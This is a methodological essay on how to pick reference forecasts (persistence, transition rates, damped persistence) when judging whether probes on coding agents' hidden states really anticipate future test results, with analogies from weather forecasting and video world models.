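Transition rates are more flexible than a single correlation. Researchers count how often each present state leads to each later one, without assuming that passes and failures are equally durable. In the 60-step run from the first section, where the tests pass from step 30 on, 29 of the 50 forecasts at a horizon of 10 steps start from a failing program, and 10 of those programs pass by the target step. The other 21 start from a passing program that still passes at the target step. A forecast of 10/29 after a failure and 1 after a pass has a Brier score of 0.13, against 0.20 for persistence and 0.24 for the base rate. This score is too optimistic because the rates were fitted to the same run they forecast, so in practice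 they have to come from other tasks. Transition rates also work when the target isn't stationary, as in this run, where the share of passes rises and the formulas above no longer hold exactly.

Transition rates can cover many states. *Taxi* (2026) sorts the steps of four agents that look for security flaws in code into 29 behaviours, such as locating code or recovering from an error. On runs not used for fitting, knowing the current behaviour cut the uncertainty about the next one from about 4.2 bits to 3.3, roughly equivalent to going from 18 equally likely options to 10. Also knowing the previous behaviour cut it by at most another 0.02 bits. A table of transitions between consecutive steps therefore captures nearly all the predictive information in the last two labels, and still leaves a probe plenty of room to do better. The rates should come from the agent being probed, since the four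 differed. Gemini 2.5 Pro, for instance, often went straight from one error recovery into another.

Voyant and colleagues give a comparable check for numerical targets. An older observation adds nothing to damped persistence if the correlation at twice the horizon equals the square of the correlation at the horizon. For example, if the correlation is 0.8 at 10 steps, it would have to be 0.64 at 20 steps. Otherwise, a reference that also uses the older observation will do better.

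For positions, the reference forecast should continue the current trend. If a ball in a video moves 3 pixels per frame, persistence is 30 pixels off after 10 frames, while continuing the motion gives the right answer until the ball hits something. A probe that has only decoded position and velocity would therefore beat persistence by a wide margin. The reference should also damp the trend, since few things move in a straight line for long. *North Atlantic thermohaline circulation predictability in a coupled ocean-atmosphere model* derives the best forecast of this kind for a slow, noisy oscillation in ocean currents, using the present value and its rate of change. The error of that forecast takes 7.2 years to reach half the long-term variance, compared with 4.4 years for persistence.

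Finally, one can fit a single forecast to everything on the list, as Knaff and Landsea did. For a coding agent, this could be a logistic regression on the present label, the step number, the time since the last edit and the recent change in the number of failing tests, with separate weights for each horizon. One should train it on the same tasks as the probe and test it at the same moments. A fitted reference can also overfit, which makes it too easy to beat, so it needs a short list of predictors and a rule for dropping useless ones. Predictors drawn from the agent's text and base rates for individual tasks would make it stronger still, but they address explanations other than persistence.

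### Who knows the present state

A persistence forecast requires knowing the present value. This matters little for weather, but with a coding agent, the evaluator, the agent and a probe may all have access to different information.

The evaluator has the most information because it has test results for every version of the program, as in the experiments by Silva and colleagues. The agent may never have run those tests, or may have last run its own before the latest edit. A probe on the hidden state is also less informative than the evaluator's results. In their tests on future states with the Laguna-XS.2 model, the best probe for whether the program currently passes had an AUROC of about 0.77 on one benchmark and 0.82 on the other, whereas the evaluator's label would score 1 by definition.

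Persistence from the evaluator's label can therefore use information that the hidden state lacks. A probe trained to predict the future might lose to it even if the hidden state contains information about the future that the decoded present state does not explain. Decoded persistence tests for this with the probe already trained on the present state. Researchers apply that probe at step t and score its output against the label at step t + k. For the Brier score, they should also rescale the output for each horizon, because the probe's confidence about the present is usually too high for a forecast.

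Its expected score is easy to work out. If the target is stationary and the reading is related to the future only through the present value, then

AUROC at the horizon = 0.5 + r × (AUROC at present − 0.5)

With r = 0.8 and a present AUROC of 0.82, decoded persistence scores 0.76 and persistence from the true label scores 0.90. If a probe trained directly on the future labels scored 0.80, it would beat decoded persistence but fall well short of persistence from the true label.

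Beating decoded persistence would show that the hidden state contains information about the future that the present-state probe did not extract. That information could concern a coming change, the difficulty of the task, or even the present state, if that probe read it badly. A poor present-state probe makes decoded persistence too easy to beat, so researchers should tune it as carefully as the probe for the future, with at least as much data and the same choice of layers. They could also average the present-state probe's last few readings, much as *Long-Range Distillation* starts from a weekly mean.

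Giving both forecasts the true current label removes the last ambiguity. The first forecast uses the label and the other reference inputs, and the second adds the hidden state. If the second does better, the reason cannot be a more accurate estimate of the agent's present state. However, this comparison doesn't measure how well the hidden state predicts on its own, which someone who wants to monitor an agent without running tests would need to know. The natural reference for such a monitor is the latest test result in the transcript, however old it is.

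### Where the last value wins and where it is too easy

Training curves give a good idea of how much the difficulty of beating a persistence forecast varies. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again*, asked language models to forecast 682 real training runs of machine-learning models. The language models saw the first 20% of a run, along with its settings, description and code, and predicted eight later points. The skill score compares the average absolute error of their predictions with that of repeating the last observed value.

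Claude Opus 5 was the best forecaster on pretraining runs, with a skill of 0.70, but LC-PFN, a curve-fitting network that uses only the numbers, reached 0.66. With LC-PFN as the reference, Claude Opus 5's skill would be about 1 − 0.30/0.34, or 0.12. Training loss nearly always keeps falling, so a forecast of no change is easy to beat. Rewards in reinforcement learning are noisier and have no such dependable trend. There, Claude Opus 5 reached 0.43 and the best curve fitter in the main comparison reached 0.13, a much larger advantage over curve fitting.

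Zhao and colleagues got a quite different result when they forecast the best score an AI research agent had reached so far. On single runs, observed through the first 5–20% of their budget, Claude Opus 5 had a skill of −0.05 and GPT-5.6 Sol −0.11, both with 95% intervals that include zero. LC-PFN did no better. The best score stays flat for long stretches between jumps, and the language models predicted gains that did not happen. Repeating the last score is also an unusually safe forecast, because a best-so-far score can never get worse. Giving GPT-5.6 Sol the task description and settings raised its error by 27%.

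Given the early parts of all runs on a task, both models could forecast the median final score, with skills of 0.33 and 0.34 relative to a forecast that repeats the last value. A simple baseline built on the ranking of the runs' scores also had a skill of 0.33, so the models had almost no advantage over a reference that used the other runs. The models were still better at ordering the tasks by how much improvement remained. GPT-5.6 Sol's ordering had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the true one, compared with 0.54 for the best baseline.

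None of these forecasts came from hidden states, but a probe that uses hidden states to predict an agent's progress would have to forecast the same flat curves. A researcher who tested it on a falling training loss could get an impressive score even if the probe had learned very little.

### Can a reference be too strong?

If researchers keep improving the reference, it may eventually include the same information they are looking for in the hidden states. An agent that tends to repair its program after a second failed attempt will show that habit in its transition rates. If its hidden states encode only the same habit, a probe will not beat a reference fitted to those rates, even though the hidden states do encode something about the future. In the extreme case, the reference could be a copy of the agent run forward from the same step, and no probe would beat it except by luck.

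ENSO-CLIPER faced a version of this objection. It allows an El Niño to develop and move across the ocean, so one can argue that it is more than climatology and persistence, and too demanding a standard. Landsea and Knaff answer that it only reproduces the average course of past events and is simpler than most of its rivals. They add that even those who disagree need some standard, and that persistence is far too easy to beat. Their answer seems right for judging whether expensive models are worth their cost, but it settles less about what a model contains, because two forecasts can be equally accurate for different reasons.

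Voyant and colleagues try to limit the escalation with three requirements. A reference should work on any dataset of the kind, need no specialist knowledge, and be the most accurate of the methods that meet the first two conditions. They prefer a simple method to an elaborate one that is only slightly better. For agents, these requirements allow step numbers, transition rates and a small regression. They exclude using another language model to analyse the transcript, which belongs to a different test. Drawing the line still takes judgement, since Voyant and colleagues count a method of their own as naive although deriving it takes a fair amount of mathematics.

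A strong reference also gives good forecasts low skill scores. *Predictability and forecast skill of solar irradiance over the contiguous United States* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2023) shows that the usual skill score is the product of predictability, which is the share of the reference's error that the best possible forecast would remove, and the fraction of that improvement the forecast achieves. If the best possible Brier score is 0.08, as assumed earlier, predictability is 0.68 against the base rate, 0.20 against persistence and 0.11 against damped persistence. Even the best possible probe would therefore have a skill of only 0.11 against damped persistence, the strongest of the three references.

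The best reference depends on which explanation a researcher wants to rule out. If that explanation is that the present state simply lasts, the reference should include the present state, the clock and the transition rates. It doesn't need the agent's written plan, because forecasting from a plan is different from assuming that the present state will last. To show that the hidden states contain more than the transcript, a researcher would need to include the plan as well. Listing the scores of several references side by side shows readers where the probe's advantage disappears, which is often more informative than a single verdict. For instance, if a probe beats the clock but not the transition rates, its forecasts may rest on the agent's habits, which is still a good finding but supports a more modest claim.

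Researchers should also choose the references before they see the probe's results. Otherwise they can get the result they want, either by stopping at the last reference the probe beats or by adding predictors until it loses. Knaff and Landsea fitted their reference forecast, ENSO-CLIPER, to data up to 1994 and then froze it. They published the program and posted its forecasts in real time, so nobody could adjust it to suit the outcome of the 1997 El Niño.

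## Coding agents and how far knowledge of the present carries forward

Silva and colleagues concluded that coding agents anticipate the programs they will write, because their probes scored above chance up to about 25 steps ahead. They did not compare those scores with a persistence forecast, but their published numbers are enough to calculate how persistent the test results would have to be for probes to score this well without foresight.

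### What the probes had to predict

Two open-weight models, Laguna-XS.2 and Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, worked on two benchmarks. SWE-Bench Verified has 500 bug-fixing tasks from Python projects, and SWE-Bench Pro has 731 harder tasks in several programming languages. Each model attempted each task up to ten times, with at most 100 steps per run. Both used mini-swe-agent, a simple framework that executes the model's commands and returns their output. The 22,714 runs contain 79,480 edits.

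Silva and colleagues evaluated the program after every edit and gave it four yes/no labels. The table shows how well the best probe could read each label for the present program.

| Label | Positive when | Laguna, Verified | Laguna, Pro | Qwen, Verified | Qwen, Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well-formedness | the program parses or compiles | 0.57 | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.74 |
| Full correctness | it passes the benchmark's tests | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
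| Partial correctness | fewer tests fail than at the start | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.81 | 0.84 |
| Regression | a test that passed at the start now fails | 0.68 | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.79 |

The probes were logistic regressions on hidden states from every fifth token, at layers 1, 11, 21, 31 and 40 of each model. The middle layers were usually best. For full correctness with Laguna-XS.2 on Verified, the AUROC rose from 0.59 at layer 1 to 0.73 at layer 21 and then fell to 0.65 at layer 40. The study's two safeguards, described in the first section, were a split by task and a control with shuffled labels.

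Silva and colleagues forecast up to 50 steps ahead and left out the last 50 steps of every run, so that all horizons used the same moments. On Verified, the best probe for full correctness with Laguna-XS.2 had an AUROC of about 0.77 for the present program, 0.55 at 25 steps ahead and 0.52 at 50. On Pro, the scores were about 0.82, 0.65 and 0.60. (The scores for the present are higher than in the table because the test moments differ.) The paper compares these curves to a hockey stick because they fall steeply over the first 25 steps and then level off.

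The paper's criterion for a "programming horizon" of length k is that a probe performs better than chance k steps ahead. By that criterion, the horizon should be at least 50 steps, the furthest distance tested, because both curves are still above 0.5 there. The headline figure of 25 steps is roughly where the curves stop falling.

### How seldom the label changes

The label can change only when the agent makes an edit, so a typical run, which has two edits, has only two opportunities for a change. In 38% of runs, the agent made at most one edit. Until the first edit, the label is the same as the original program's. For full correctness, that label is "fail" because every task starts with something to fix.

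Suppose a 52-step run has two edits. A forecast five steps ahead can span an edit from at most 10 of the 47 possible starting steps. A forecast of no change is therefore right from at least 37 of the 47 starting steps, or about 79%, whatever the edits do.

Once a program passes its tests, it usually keeps passing. In *Termination Lag*, Cim, Topcu and Kandemir (2026) saved the program after every step of an agent's work and later ran the benchmark's tests on each version. One of their models was Laguna-XS.2, which they ran on Verified, though with a different framework (OpenHands) and a limit of 250 steps. Among the runs that reached a correct program, the program stayed correct to the end in 84%, was broken and then repaired in 11%, and ended up broken in 5%. In solved runs, the agent continued for a median of 57 steps after its first correct version, mostly running tests and reading files.

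The label therefore stays at "pass" for dozens of steps, with almost no change. A forecaster who knows that the program passes now can predict with some confidence that it will still pass 25 steps later, even if the agent has no plan.

Agents sometimes break code they have already fixed. *Coherence Collapse* (2026) describes an agent that wrote the exact reference fix at step 34. Fourteen steps later, it attempted the same fix again over a larger block of code, accidentally deleted a necessary assignment, and ended up without a working repair. A forecast of no change would miss that reversal. The label is also less stable on some benchmarks. On SWE-bench Multilingual, which covers nine programming languages, Cim and colleagues found that Laguna-XS.2 broke its correct program in 39% of the runs that reached one, although it repaired most of them.

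### What a reading of the present is worth later

The previous section's formula for decoded persistence assumes a stationary target. Full correctness isn't stationary, since programs start out broken and many end up working. A more general version of the formula needs only one number from the labels.

Suppose a score, such as a probe's output, has an AUROC of A on the present label and contains no information about the future beyond that label. To find its AUROC on the label k steps later, we draw one moment from those where the program will pass k steps later and one from those where it will fail. Let a be the probability that the program already passes at the first moment, and b the probability that it already passes at the second.

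| Program now, at the moment before a later pass | Program now, at the moment before a later failure | Probability | Chance that the score ranks the pair correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| passes | fails | a(1 − b) | A |
| fails | passes | (1 − a)b | 1 − A |
| same label at both moments | same label at both moments | the rest | 0.5 |

Adding up the cases gives

AUROC at k = 0.5 + (A − 0.5) × [a(1 − b) − (1 − a)b]

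The products of a and b cancel, which leaves

AUROC at k = 0.5 + (A − 0.5)s, where s = a − b

The score keeps its full AUROC if the label never changes (s = 1) and falls to chance if the present label is unrelated to the later one (s = 0). When passes are equally common now and later, s is the correlation between the two labels, written r in the previous section. It is also the persistence forecast's hit rate minus its false-alarm rate.

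We can check the formula on the 60-step run from the first section. Of the 31 moments followed by a pass 10 steps later, 21 are already passing, and none of the moments followed by a failure are, so s is 0.68. The true present label has an A of 1, so the formula gives 0.84, the same as counting pairs. For a probe with an A of 0.77, the formula would give 0.68.

One might hope that training a new probe for each horizon avoids the problem, because such a probe never sees the present label. It doesn't. If the hidden state h is related to the future only through the present label, then

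P(pass later | h) = u + (v − u) × P(pass now | h)

where u is the probability of a later pass if the program fails now, and v is the same probability if it passes now. As long as v is larger than u, the right-hand side rises with the probability that the program passes now. The best possible forecast therefore ranks moments in exactly the same order as the best possible reading of the present.

Machine-learning research on unreliable labels covers this situation. *Noise-tolerant fair classification* (2019) describes "mutually contaminated" data, in which each observed class mixes the two true classes. Moments before a later pass are such a mixture, because some of the programs already pass and others fail. If α and β are the fractions of the two observed classes that belong to the wrong true class, s is 1 − α − β. *On Symmetric Losses for Learning from Corrupted Labels* (2019) credits Menon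 and colleagues with showing in 2015 that the scorer with the best AUROC on contaminated labels also has the best AUROC on clean ones. A probe trained on results 25 steps ahead can therefore end up predicting present results, with the later results serving as noisy labels.

### The persistence that would reproduce the scores

Silva and colleagues do not report s, but the formula gives the value that would reproduce each of their scores without anticipation, which is (AUROC at the horizon − 0.5) / (A − 0.5). The last column shows the score for persistence from the true label if s had that value.

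| Benchmark and horizon | Published AUROC | Required s | Persistence from the true label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verified, 25 steps | 0.55 | 0.19 | 0.59 |
| Verified, 50 steps | 0.52 | 0.07 | 0.54 |
| Pro, 25 steps | 0.65 | 0.47 | 0.73 |
| Pro, 50 steps | 0.60 | 0.31 | 0.66 |

The published scores are approximate. Because of rounding alone, the required s at 25 steps could range from 0.16 to 0.21 on Verified and from 0.45 to 0.49 on Pro.

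If the true s on Verified is 0.19 at 25 steps, hidden states that encode only the present result would give the published 0.55. If it is 0.05, they would give only 0.51, so the probe must have detected something other than the present result.

A rough calculation suggests that the requirement of 0.19 is not excessive. In the solved runs of Laguna-XS.2 on Verified, Cim and colleagues found that the first correct program appeared at a median of step 38 and the run ended at a median of step 95. Suppose that every solved run follows this timetable and never breaks the program, and that the program fails throughout every other run. Leaving out the last 50 steps keeps steps 1 to 45 of each solved run. The program will pass 25 steps after each of the 33 steps from 13 to 45, and it already passes at the last 8 of them. It never passes at a step that precedes a later failure, so s is 8/33, or 0.24.

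With an A of 0.77, the AUROC in this sketch falls to 0.62 at 10 steps and 0.57 at 25. From 37 steps on, it stays at 0.55, because all 45 moments now lead to a pass and s can't fall further. The curve has the same hockey-stick shape as the published ones, including the plateau above chance, even though the score contains information about the future only through the present label.

The sketch does not estimate s in Silva and colleagues' data. The timing of real runs varies a great deal and also depends on the framework. When Cim and colleagues ran another model, Qwen3-Coder, in both frameworks, its first correct program came at a median of step 30 in OpenHands and step 22 in mini-swe-agent. Such shifts have a large effect on s. If the first correct program came at step 26 of a 100-step run, s would be 0.50 at 25 steps, slightly more than the published result on Pro requires.

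The agents may still anticipate their future programs, but the published scores cannot support that claim until someone measures s, which takes only the labels and a few lines of code.

Even if s were known, the comparison would be approximate, because the formula assumes that the probe is equally accurate about the present whatever happens next. The probe might be more accurate on a program that has passed for 30 steps than on one that has just started passing, and these programs may also differ in how likely they are to keep passing. A small difference between the formula's result and the published score, in either direction, would therefore mean little.

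The published curves for separate layers offer another check. Since s depends only on the labels, it is the same for every layer. If the probes merely carry the present forward, every layer should lose the same proportion of its lead over chance by a given horizon. For example, if the lead at 25 steps were a fifth of its original size at layer 21 but half at layer 40, persistence could not easily explain the difference.

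### The case for foresight

Silva and colleagues found the hockey stick with both models on both benchmarks. It also appears when the longest horizon is 15 steps, which keeps 90–99% of runs in the analysis, compared with 40–60% for a longest horizon of 50. Probes for the present program also work on a benchmark they weren't trained on. With Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, the full-correctness probe trained on Pro had an AUROC of 0.78 on Verified, compared with 0.83 for the probe trained on Verified.

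These results make it very unlikely that the signal is due to chance or specific to one benchmark. They are less helpful for deciding whether it reflects foresight or persistence, because labels persist in all of these settings and a curve produced entirely by persistence would replicate just as well. The transfer results also concern only the present program.

The way coding agents work provides a better argument for foresight. Cim and colleagues found that 70% of the Laguna-XS.2 runs that reached a correct program on Verified did so with the first edit to the source code. That edit came at a median of step 36, after a long period of reading files and running commands. The agent must have worked out the repair by the time it wrote the edit, so it would be odd if the hidden states just before contained no trace of whether the repair was right. Silva and colleagues also point out that training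 should encourage such representations, because predicting the next line of a function is easier if the model has learned what the code does, and developers often train coding models further on test results.

This makes foresight over a few steps quite plausible, but foresight over 25 steps is a bolder claim because the agent may not yet have opened the file it will change.

The study labels whole steps, so the reasoning an agent writes immediately before an edit command gets the label of the program after that edit. The scores for the present (horizon 0) therefore include some cases where the probe predicts the result of an edit the agent is about to make.

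The authors studied only two models, in one framework and on two benchmarks. They expect to find the same horizons in frontier models but say this remains to be shown. They attribute the low scores for well-formedness on Verified to the labels, over 92% of which are positive. They don't claim that the agent uses the information the probes find. They think the most interesting properties to predict are those that flip often and take longest to achieve. Persistence is a poor forecast of a property that flips often, so a high score there would be much stronger evidence.

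### Comparing moments with the same present label

The public data allow a more direct test that doesn't depend on the value of s. A researcher keeps only moments with the same present label and checks whether the probe still ranks their future outcomes. Among these moments, a and b are equal and s is zero, so carrying the present forward gives an AUROC of exactly 0.5. If the probe reliably scores higher, the excess must come from something other than the present label.

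The natural steps to keep are those before any version of the program has passed, including every step of the runs that never succeed. Leaving those runs out would mean using the outcome to select the test cases.

Testing the existing probe for 25 steps ahead on these moments would show whether the published curve reflects any foresight. However, that probe was trained on all moments and may have learned mostly to detect the present state, so a low score would not show that the hidden states lack information about the future. A new probe trained only on moments before the first success would test for that information more fairly.

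A stricter version keeps only the steps before the agent's first edit of any kind. An agent that has just made an edit is in a recognisably different situation from one that is still reading, and this difference alone can produce high scores. Suppose that 60% of steps come before the first edit, when the program always fails, and that the program passes at half of the remaining steps. A score based only on whether the agent has made an edit would have an AUROC of 0.875 on the present label, with no information about whether the edit was any good. Before the first edit, all runs of a task have the same program and differ only in what the agent has read and written so far. Since so many successes come with the first edit, this period should still include many of the changes that a probe would have to predict.

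Even among moments when the program fails, a probe can predict the future from the step number. In the sketch above, the program fails at steps 1 to 37. If the probe predicts 25 steps ahead, the program will still be failing for moments at steps 1 to 12 and passing for moments at steps 13 to 37, so the step number alone would rank those moments perfectly. A probe can probably read the step number from the hidden states. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction*, which reused these runs to study task difficulty, found that hidden states encode the length of a run with an R² of up to 0.98, where 1 would be perfect. The comparison should therefore use moments at the same step, or at least within a narrow range of steps.

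Task difficulty has a similar effect, because a probe can detect that a task is easy without any information about how the particular run is going. The same reanalysis found that hidden states identify the software project almost perfectly, with an AUROC of up to 1.00.

The original study contains a hint of this too. On Pro, the well-formedness probe for Laguna-XS.2 had an AUROC of 0.76 at layer 1, nearly as high as the 0.78 at its best layer. A single layer probably can't compute whether a program compiles. But Pro includes several programming languages, and if they differ in how often programs fail to compile, a probe could do well by detecting the language. This would also explain why the layer-1 probe dropped to 0.48 on Verified, where all the tasks are in Python. Silva and colleagues attribute the poor transfer of the well-formedness probes to the different failure rates on the two benchmarks,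 which is compatible with this explanation. Full correctness looks less vulnerable, since layer 1 scored far below the middle layers and the probes transferred reasonably well. But signs that a bug is easy could also transfer between benchmarks.

Because each task has ten runs, the probe can be tested on runs of the same task by the same model, which controls for task difficulty. Suppose all ten runs of a task have a failing program at step 20, and four pass at step 45. Pairing each run that passes with each that doesn't gives 4 × 6 = 24 pairs with the same present label, step number and task. If the probe gives the run that will pass a higher score in 15 of the 24 pairs, its AUROC is 0.625. Combining such pairs over all tasks and steps gives an overall score. Tasks on which all ten runs pass by the target step, or none do, contribute no pairs, so the result will be less precise than the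 original AUROC from millions of hidden states.

The test should also change how the study treats the ends of runs. Leaving out the last 50 steps removes every run of 50 steps or fewer, which is close to half of the collection. A 60-step run contributes only its first 10 steps, and because runs are limited to 100 steps, none contributes a step after its 50th. Whether a step is included therefore depends on how much longer the agent will keep working. Agents often stop some time after solving a task, so this rule probably removes many quick successes.

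One solution is to use the final program's label whenever the run ends before the target step. The outcome to predict is then whether the program will pass 25 steps from now or when the agent stops, whichever comes first. All runs can stay in the analysis, and no moment drops out because of what happens later.

Researchers could do this test on existing runs. According to *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction*, the public records include the exact tokens the models processed, so anyone with the open weights can recover the hidden states by feeding those tokens through the model again.

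If the AUROC were close to 0.5 at every horizon, the published curves would probably reflect a mixture of the present state, the step number and the difficulty of the task. A score clearly above 0.5 would show that the hidden states distinguish runs that will soon be repaired from runs of the same task that will not, although the agent's written reasoning might contain the same information. Because agents do so much work before their first edit, the signal would probably be clear over the last few steps before a successful edit and weak or absent at 25 steps. The agents' programming horizon would then be real but much shorter than the published curves suggest.

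## Skill at each horizon, with video world models as the test case

The coding agents' 25-step horizon summarizes a curve of scores in one number. Weather forecasters also publish such numbers, but they calculate skill at each lead time and check that it is too large to be due to chance.

### One score for each lead time

Forecasts get worse as the lead time grows, so an average score over lead times depends on how many forecasts were made at each one. A forecasting centre could raise its average by issuing more forecasts for tomorrow. The average also doesn't help a farmer decide whether a forecast for three weeks from now is worth reading.

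*The AI Weather Quest* (Talib, Loegel and colleagues, 2026) describes a contest, run by the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), that scores each lead time separately. Every week, teams forecast temperature, air pressure and precipitation around the world for days 19–25 and days 26–32. For each location, they give probabilities for five ranges that were equally common in past years. The contest scores these forecasts with a version of the Brier score for ordered categories and compares them with climatology, which gives each range a 20% probability. Climatology is hard to beat so far ahead. Last winter, only seven of the 18 eligible teams beat it at each lead time, according to ECMWF's *DJF Awards presentation* (2026).

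*Advancing Subseasonal Forecasting with Machine Learning* (Guan, Mouatadid et al., 2026) describes the system that came first for every variable and lead time in autumn 2025. Its skill for precipitation was only 0.06–0.07. The physics-based models of six forecasting centres all had negative skill, while their combined forecast had slightly positive skill. The winning system was twice as skilful as this combined forecast in the third week and three times as skilful in the fourth, a difference that a single figure for both weeks would not show.

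### Where skill runs out

Buizza and Leutbecher (2015), in *The Forecast Skill Horizon*, define the horizon as the lead time at which a forecast stops being significantly better than climatology. They took 107 ECMWF forecasts from one year, each consisting of 51 simulations that together gave a probability distribution for every day up to day 32. They compared these with a climatological distribution built from 100 past weather sequences at the same time of year. The forecasts counted as skilful if their average score was better at the 99% significance level, in a test that allowed for the similarity of forecasts started a few days apart.

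The horizon for the weather at a single place and moment was about 16 to 23 days, depending on the variable and region. Averages over several days were predictable for longer, with each extra day of averaging adding about half a day to the horizon. Forecasts of some averages were still skilful at the last available lead time, so Buizza and Leutbecher give only a lower bound for their horizons, such as ">28 days".

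The base rate is the counterpart of climatology for an agent, but it is too weak a reference at short horizons. A probe's skill horizon should therefore be the longest horizon at which it reliably predicts better than the best available reference.

The word "reliably" makes the skill horizon depend on the amount of data, so researchers should report the sample size with it. Suppose a probe's skill halves every five steps and the test set is large enough to detect a skill of 0.04. Four times as many independent runs would halve the uncertainty, so researchers could detect a skill of 0.02. The horizon would then be five steps longer, even though the agent and probe were the same.

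It also needs an exact target. "The tests pass 25 steps from now" is a different target from "the tests pass at most of the next 25 steps". The second is more like a weather average, so a probe will probably have a longer horizon for it.

Some forecasters judge skill by a fixed threshold instead of a reference forecast. *AIFS-SUBS* (Schloer, Tietsche and colleagues, 2026) tests an AI weather model on the Madden–Julian Oscillation, a region of cloud and rain that moves eastwards around the tropics over several weeks. It counts a forecast as skilful as long as its correlation with the observations exceeds 0.5. The AI model's forecasts of the oscillation's cloud pattern were skilful up to 33 days ahead, compared with 25 days for ECMWF's physics-based model.

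An unbiased forecast that varies as much as the outcomes, as persistence does, beats the long-term average only if its correlation with the outcomes exceeds 0.5. Shrinking the forecast toward the average by the right amount lets it beat the average at any positive correlation. Requiring a correlation above 0.5 can therefore give a shorter horizon than testing for positive skill.

### Skill horizons and the limit of predictability

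A skill horizon describes one forecasting system, while the limit of predictability is the point beyond which no system could do better than the base rate. Buizza and Leutbecher's results show how far apart the two can be. Before scoring the forecasts, they removed each forecast's average error, estimated from 20 years of earlier cases. The table gives the horizons in days for the air temperature about 1.5 kilometres up.

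| Region and target | Without correction | With correction |
|---|---|---|
| Northern mid-latitudes, single moment | 19.5 | 23 |
| Northern mid-latitudes, 8-day average | 21.5 | >28 |
| Tropics, single moment | 12.5 | 22 |
| Tropics, 8-day average | 6.5 | >28 |

The correction did not change how predictable the atmosphere was. In the tropics, averaging even shortened the uncorrected horizon, probably because it removed the random variation in the weather but not the model's systematic error.

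The 33-day and 25-day figures for the Madden–Julian Oscillation also cover the same five years of weather, so the eight-day difference comes entirely from the models. Schloer and colleagues caution that those years contain few independent episodes.

Nobody knows how far ahead weather can be predicted. Buizza and Leutbecher cite a theoretical estimate of 16.8 days, which Edward Lorenz made in 1969 with a very simple model, and another of about 45 days from 2008.

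For an agent, the gap between horizon and limit can be just as large. A linear probe on one layer may lose skill at 10 steps even though a probe on another layer, or a different kind of probe, would have skill at 20. The agent's future may also depend on the contents of files it hasn't opened yet, which no probe could detect in its hidden state.

### The strongest reference changes with the horizon

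In the running Brier example, the present and future test results have a correlation of 0.8 at 10 steps. If the correlation falls by the same factor every 10 steps, the formulas from the section on references give these Brier scores:

| Horizon | Correlation | Persistence | Base rate | Damped persistence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 steps | 0.80 | 0.100 | 0.250 | 0.090 |
| 20 steps | 0.64 | 0.180 | 0.250 | 0.148 |
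| 30 steps | 0.51 | 0.244 | 0.250 | 0.184 |
| 40 steps | 0.41 | 0.295 | 0.250 | 0.208 |
| 50 steps | 0.33 | 0.336 | 0.250 | 0.223 |

Persistence is the better of the two simple references up to 31 steps, where the correlation drops to 0.5. After that the base rate is better. Damped persistence shifts smoothly from persistence to the base rate as the horizon grows.

A study that uses only one of the simple references at all horizons will get misleading results at either short or long horizons. For example, a useless probe that always outputs 0.5 has an apparent skill against persistence that rises from −1.5 at 10 steps to +0.26 at 50, only because persistence becomes such a poor forecast.

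Using the base rate as the only reference causes the opposite error. Persistence then has a skill horizon of 31 steps. Damped persistence still has a skill of 0.11 at 50 steps, so a hidden state that encodes only the present could have a horizon of 50 steps or more, given enough data.

Even three weeks ahead, climatology may not be the strongest reference for weather. Guan and colleagues describe a system with two components, one of which is much like damped persistence but blends a physics-based forecast with the recent observations and climatology. On its own, this component significantly outperformed ECMWF's standard corrected forecasts for every variable and lead time except pressure in the fourth week. Part of that gain may come from better hedging rather than from the recent observations.

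### The same runs at every horizon

Buizza and Leutbecher could follow all their forecasts to the end of the month because the weather always continues. An agent's run can end before the time being forecast, so a 30-step run can't be used to test a forecast 40 steps ahead.

This alone can change the shape of a skill curve. Suppose that half of the forecasts at a horizon of 5 steps come from quick runs, on which a probe has a skill of 0.30, and half from slow runs, on which it has a skill of 0.10. If the reference makes equally large errors on both, the overall skill is 0.20. At 40 steps, the quick runs have ended and the overall skill is 0.10, even though the probe is as good on slow runs as it was at 5 steps. If the probe were better on slow runs than on quick ones, its skill would appear to rise.

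The AI Weather Quest had a similar problem when comparing seasons. Talib and colleagues counted five models with positive skill at both lead times in the contest's first season and seven in its second. To them, this and the higher scores among lower-ranked teams suggested that teams were improving their systems. But according to ECMWF's *Advisory Board Meeting #1 Summary of results* (2026), much of the growth in the number of skilful models over the first year came from new models. Among models that had taken part in at least 80% of the weeks, the number with positive skill stayed fairly stable.

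Silva and colleagues left out the last 50 steps of every run, a rule that keeps the same mix at every horizon but discards much of the data. For Qwen3.6-35B-A3B on SWE-Bench Verified, only 2,001 of 4,998 runs reach 50 steps. A 40-step run has 35 moments from which to forecast 5 steps ahead, and the rule discards all of them. The resulting curve compares horizons fairly, but only for the early part of long runs.

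Publishing two curves would preserve more of the data. One would use the same moments at every horizon, so that its shape reflects only the horizon. The other would use every moment available at each horizon and show the number of runs beside each point.

### A copy of the model without its predictor

The coding-agent study lacks a comparison with persistence, but a study of video models made one at seven horizons. World models predict how their surroundings will develop, and robotics researchers use them to plan a robot's movements or as a starting point for training. Meta's V-JEPA 2 and its successor, V-JEPA 2.1, each have an encoder that turns a video clip into numerical features and a predictor that uses these to estimate the features of another part of the video. The models don't generate images of the future.

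Researchers often choose among world models by their prediction scores. *Prediction or Persistence?* (Maheshwari, 2026) argues that such a score combines the quality of the encoder, how closely the near future resembles the recent past, and what the predictor contributes. Only the predictor's contribution is prediction in the usual sense.

Maheshwari's test uses first-person videos of people doing housework. In each trial, the model receives a clip of 1 to 7 seconds and has to pick its true continuation from eleven candidates. The other ten come from the same video, some from before the clip and some from after the continuation, so recognising the room doesn't help. Random guessing would be right one time in eleven (0.091). The predictor estimates the features of the continuation, and the model's answer is the candidate with the closest features. The test measures closeness the same way as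 the model's training did, so it needs no additional probe.

The control uses the same model but replaces the predictor's output with a copy of the clip's own features, then picks the candidate most similar to them. The encoder, candidates and distance measure are identical, so any difference in accuracy must come from the predictor. This control is close to decoded persistence for a coding agent, because it starts from the model's own representation of the present.

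All models had the same 27,000 trials, from 704 videos. ViT-L and ViT-H are a smaller and a larger version of V-JEPA 2.

| Model | Accuracy | Accuracy of control | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA 2.1 | 0.736 | 0.444 | +0.291 |
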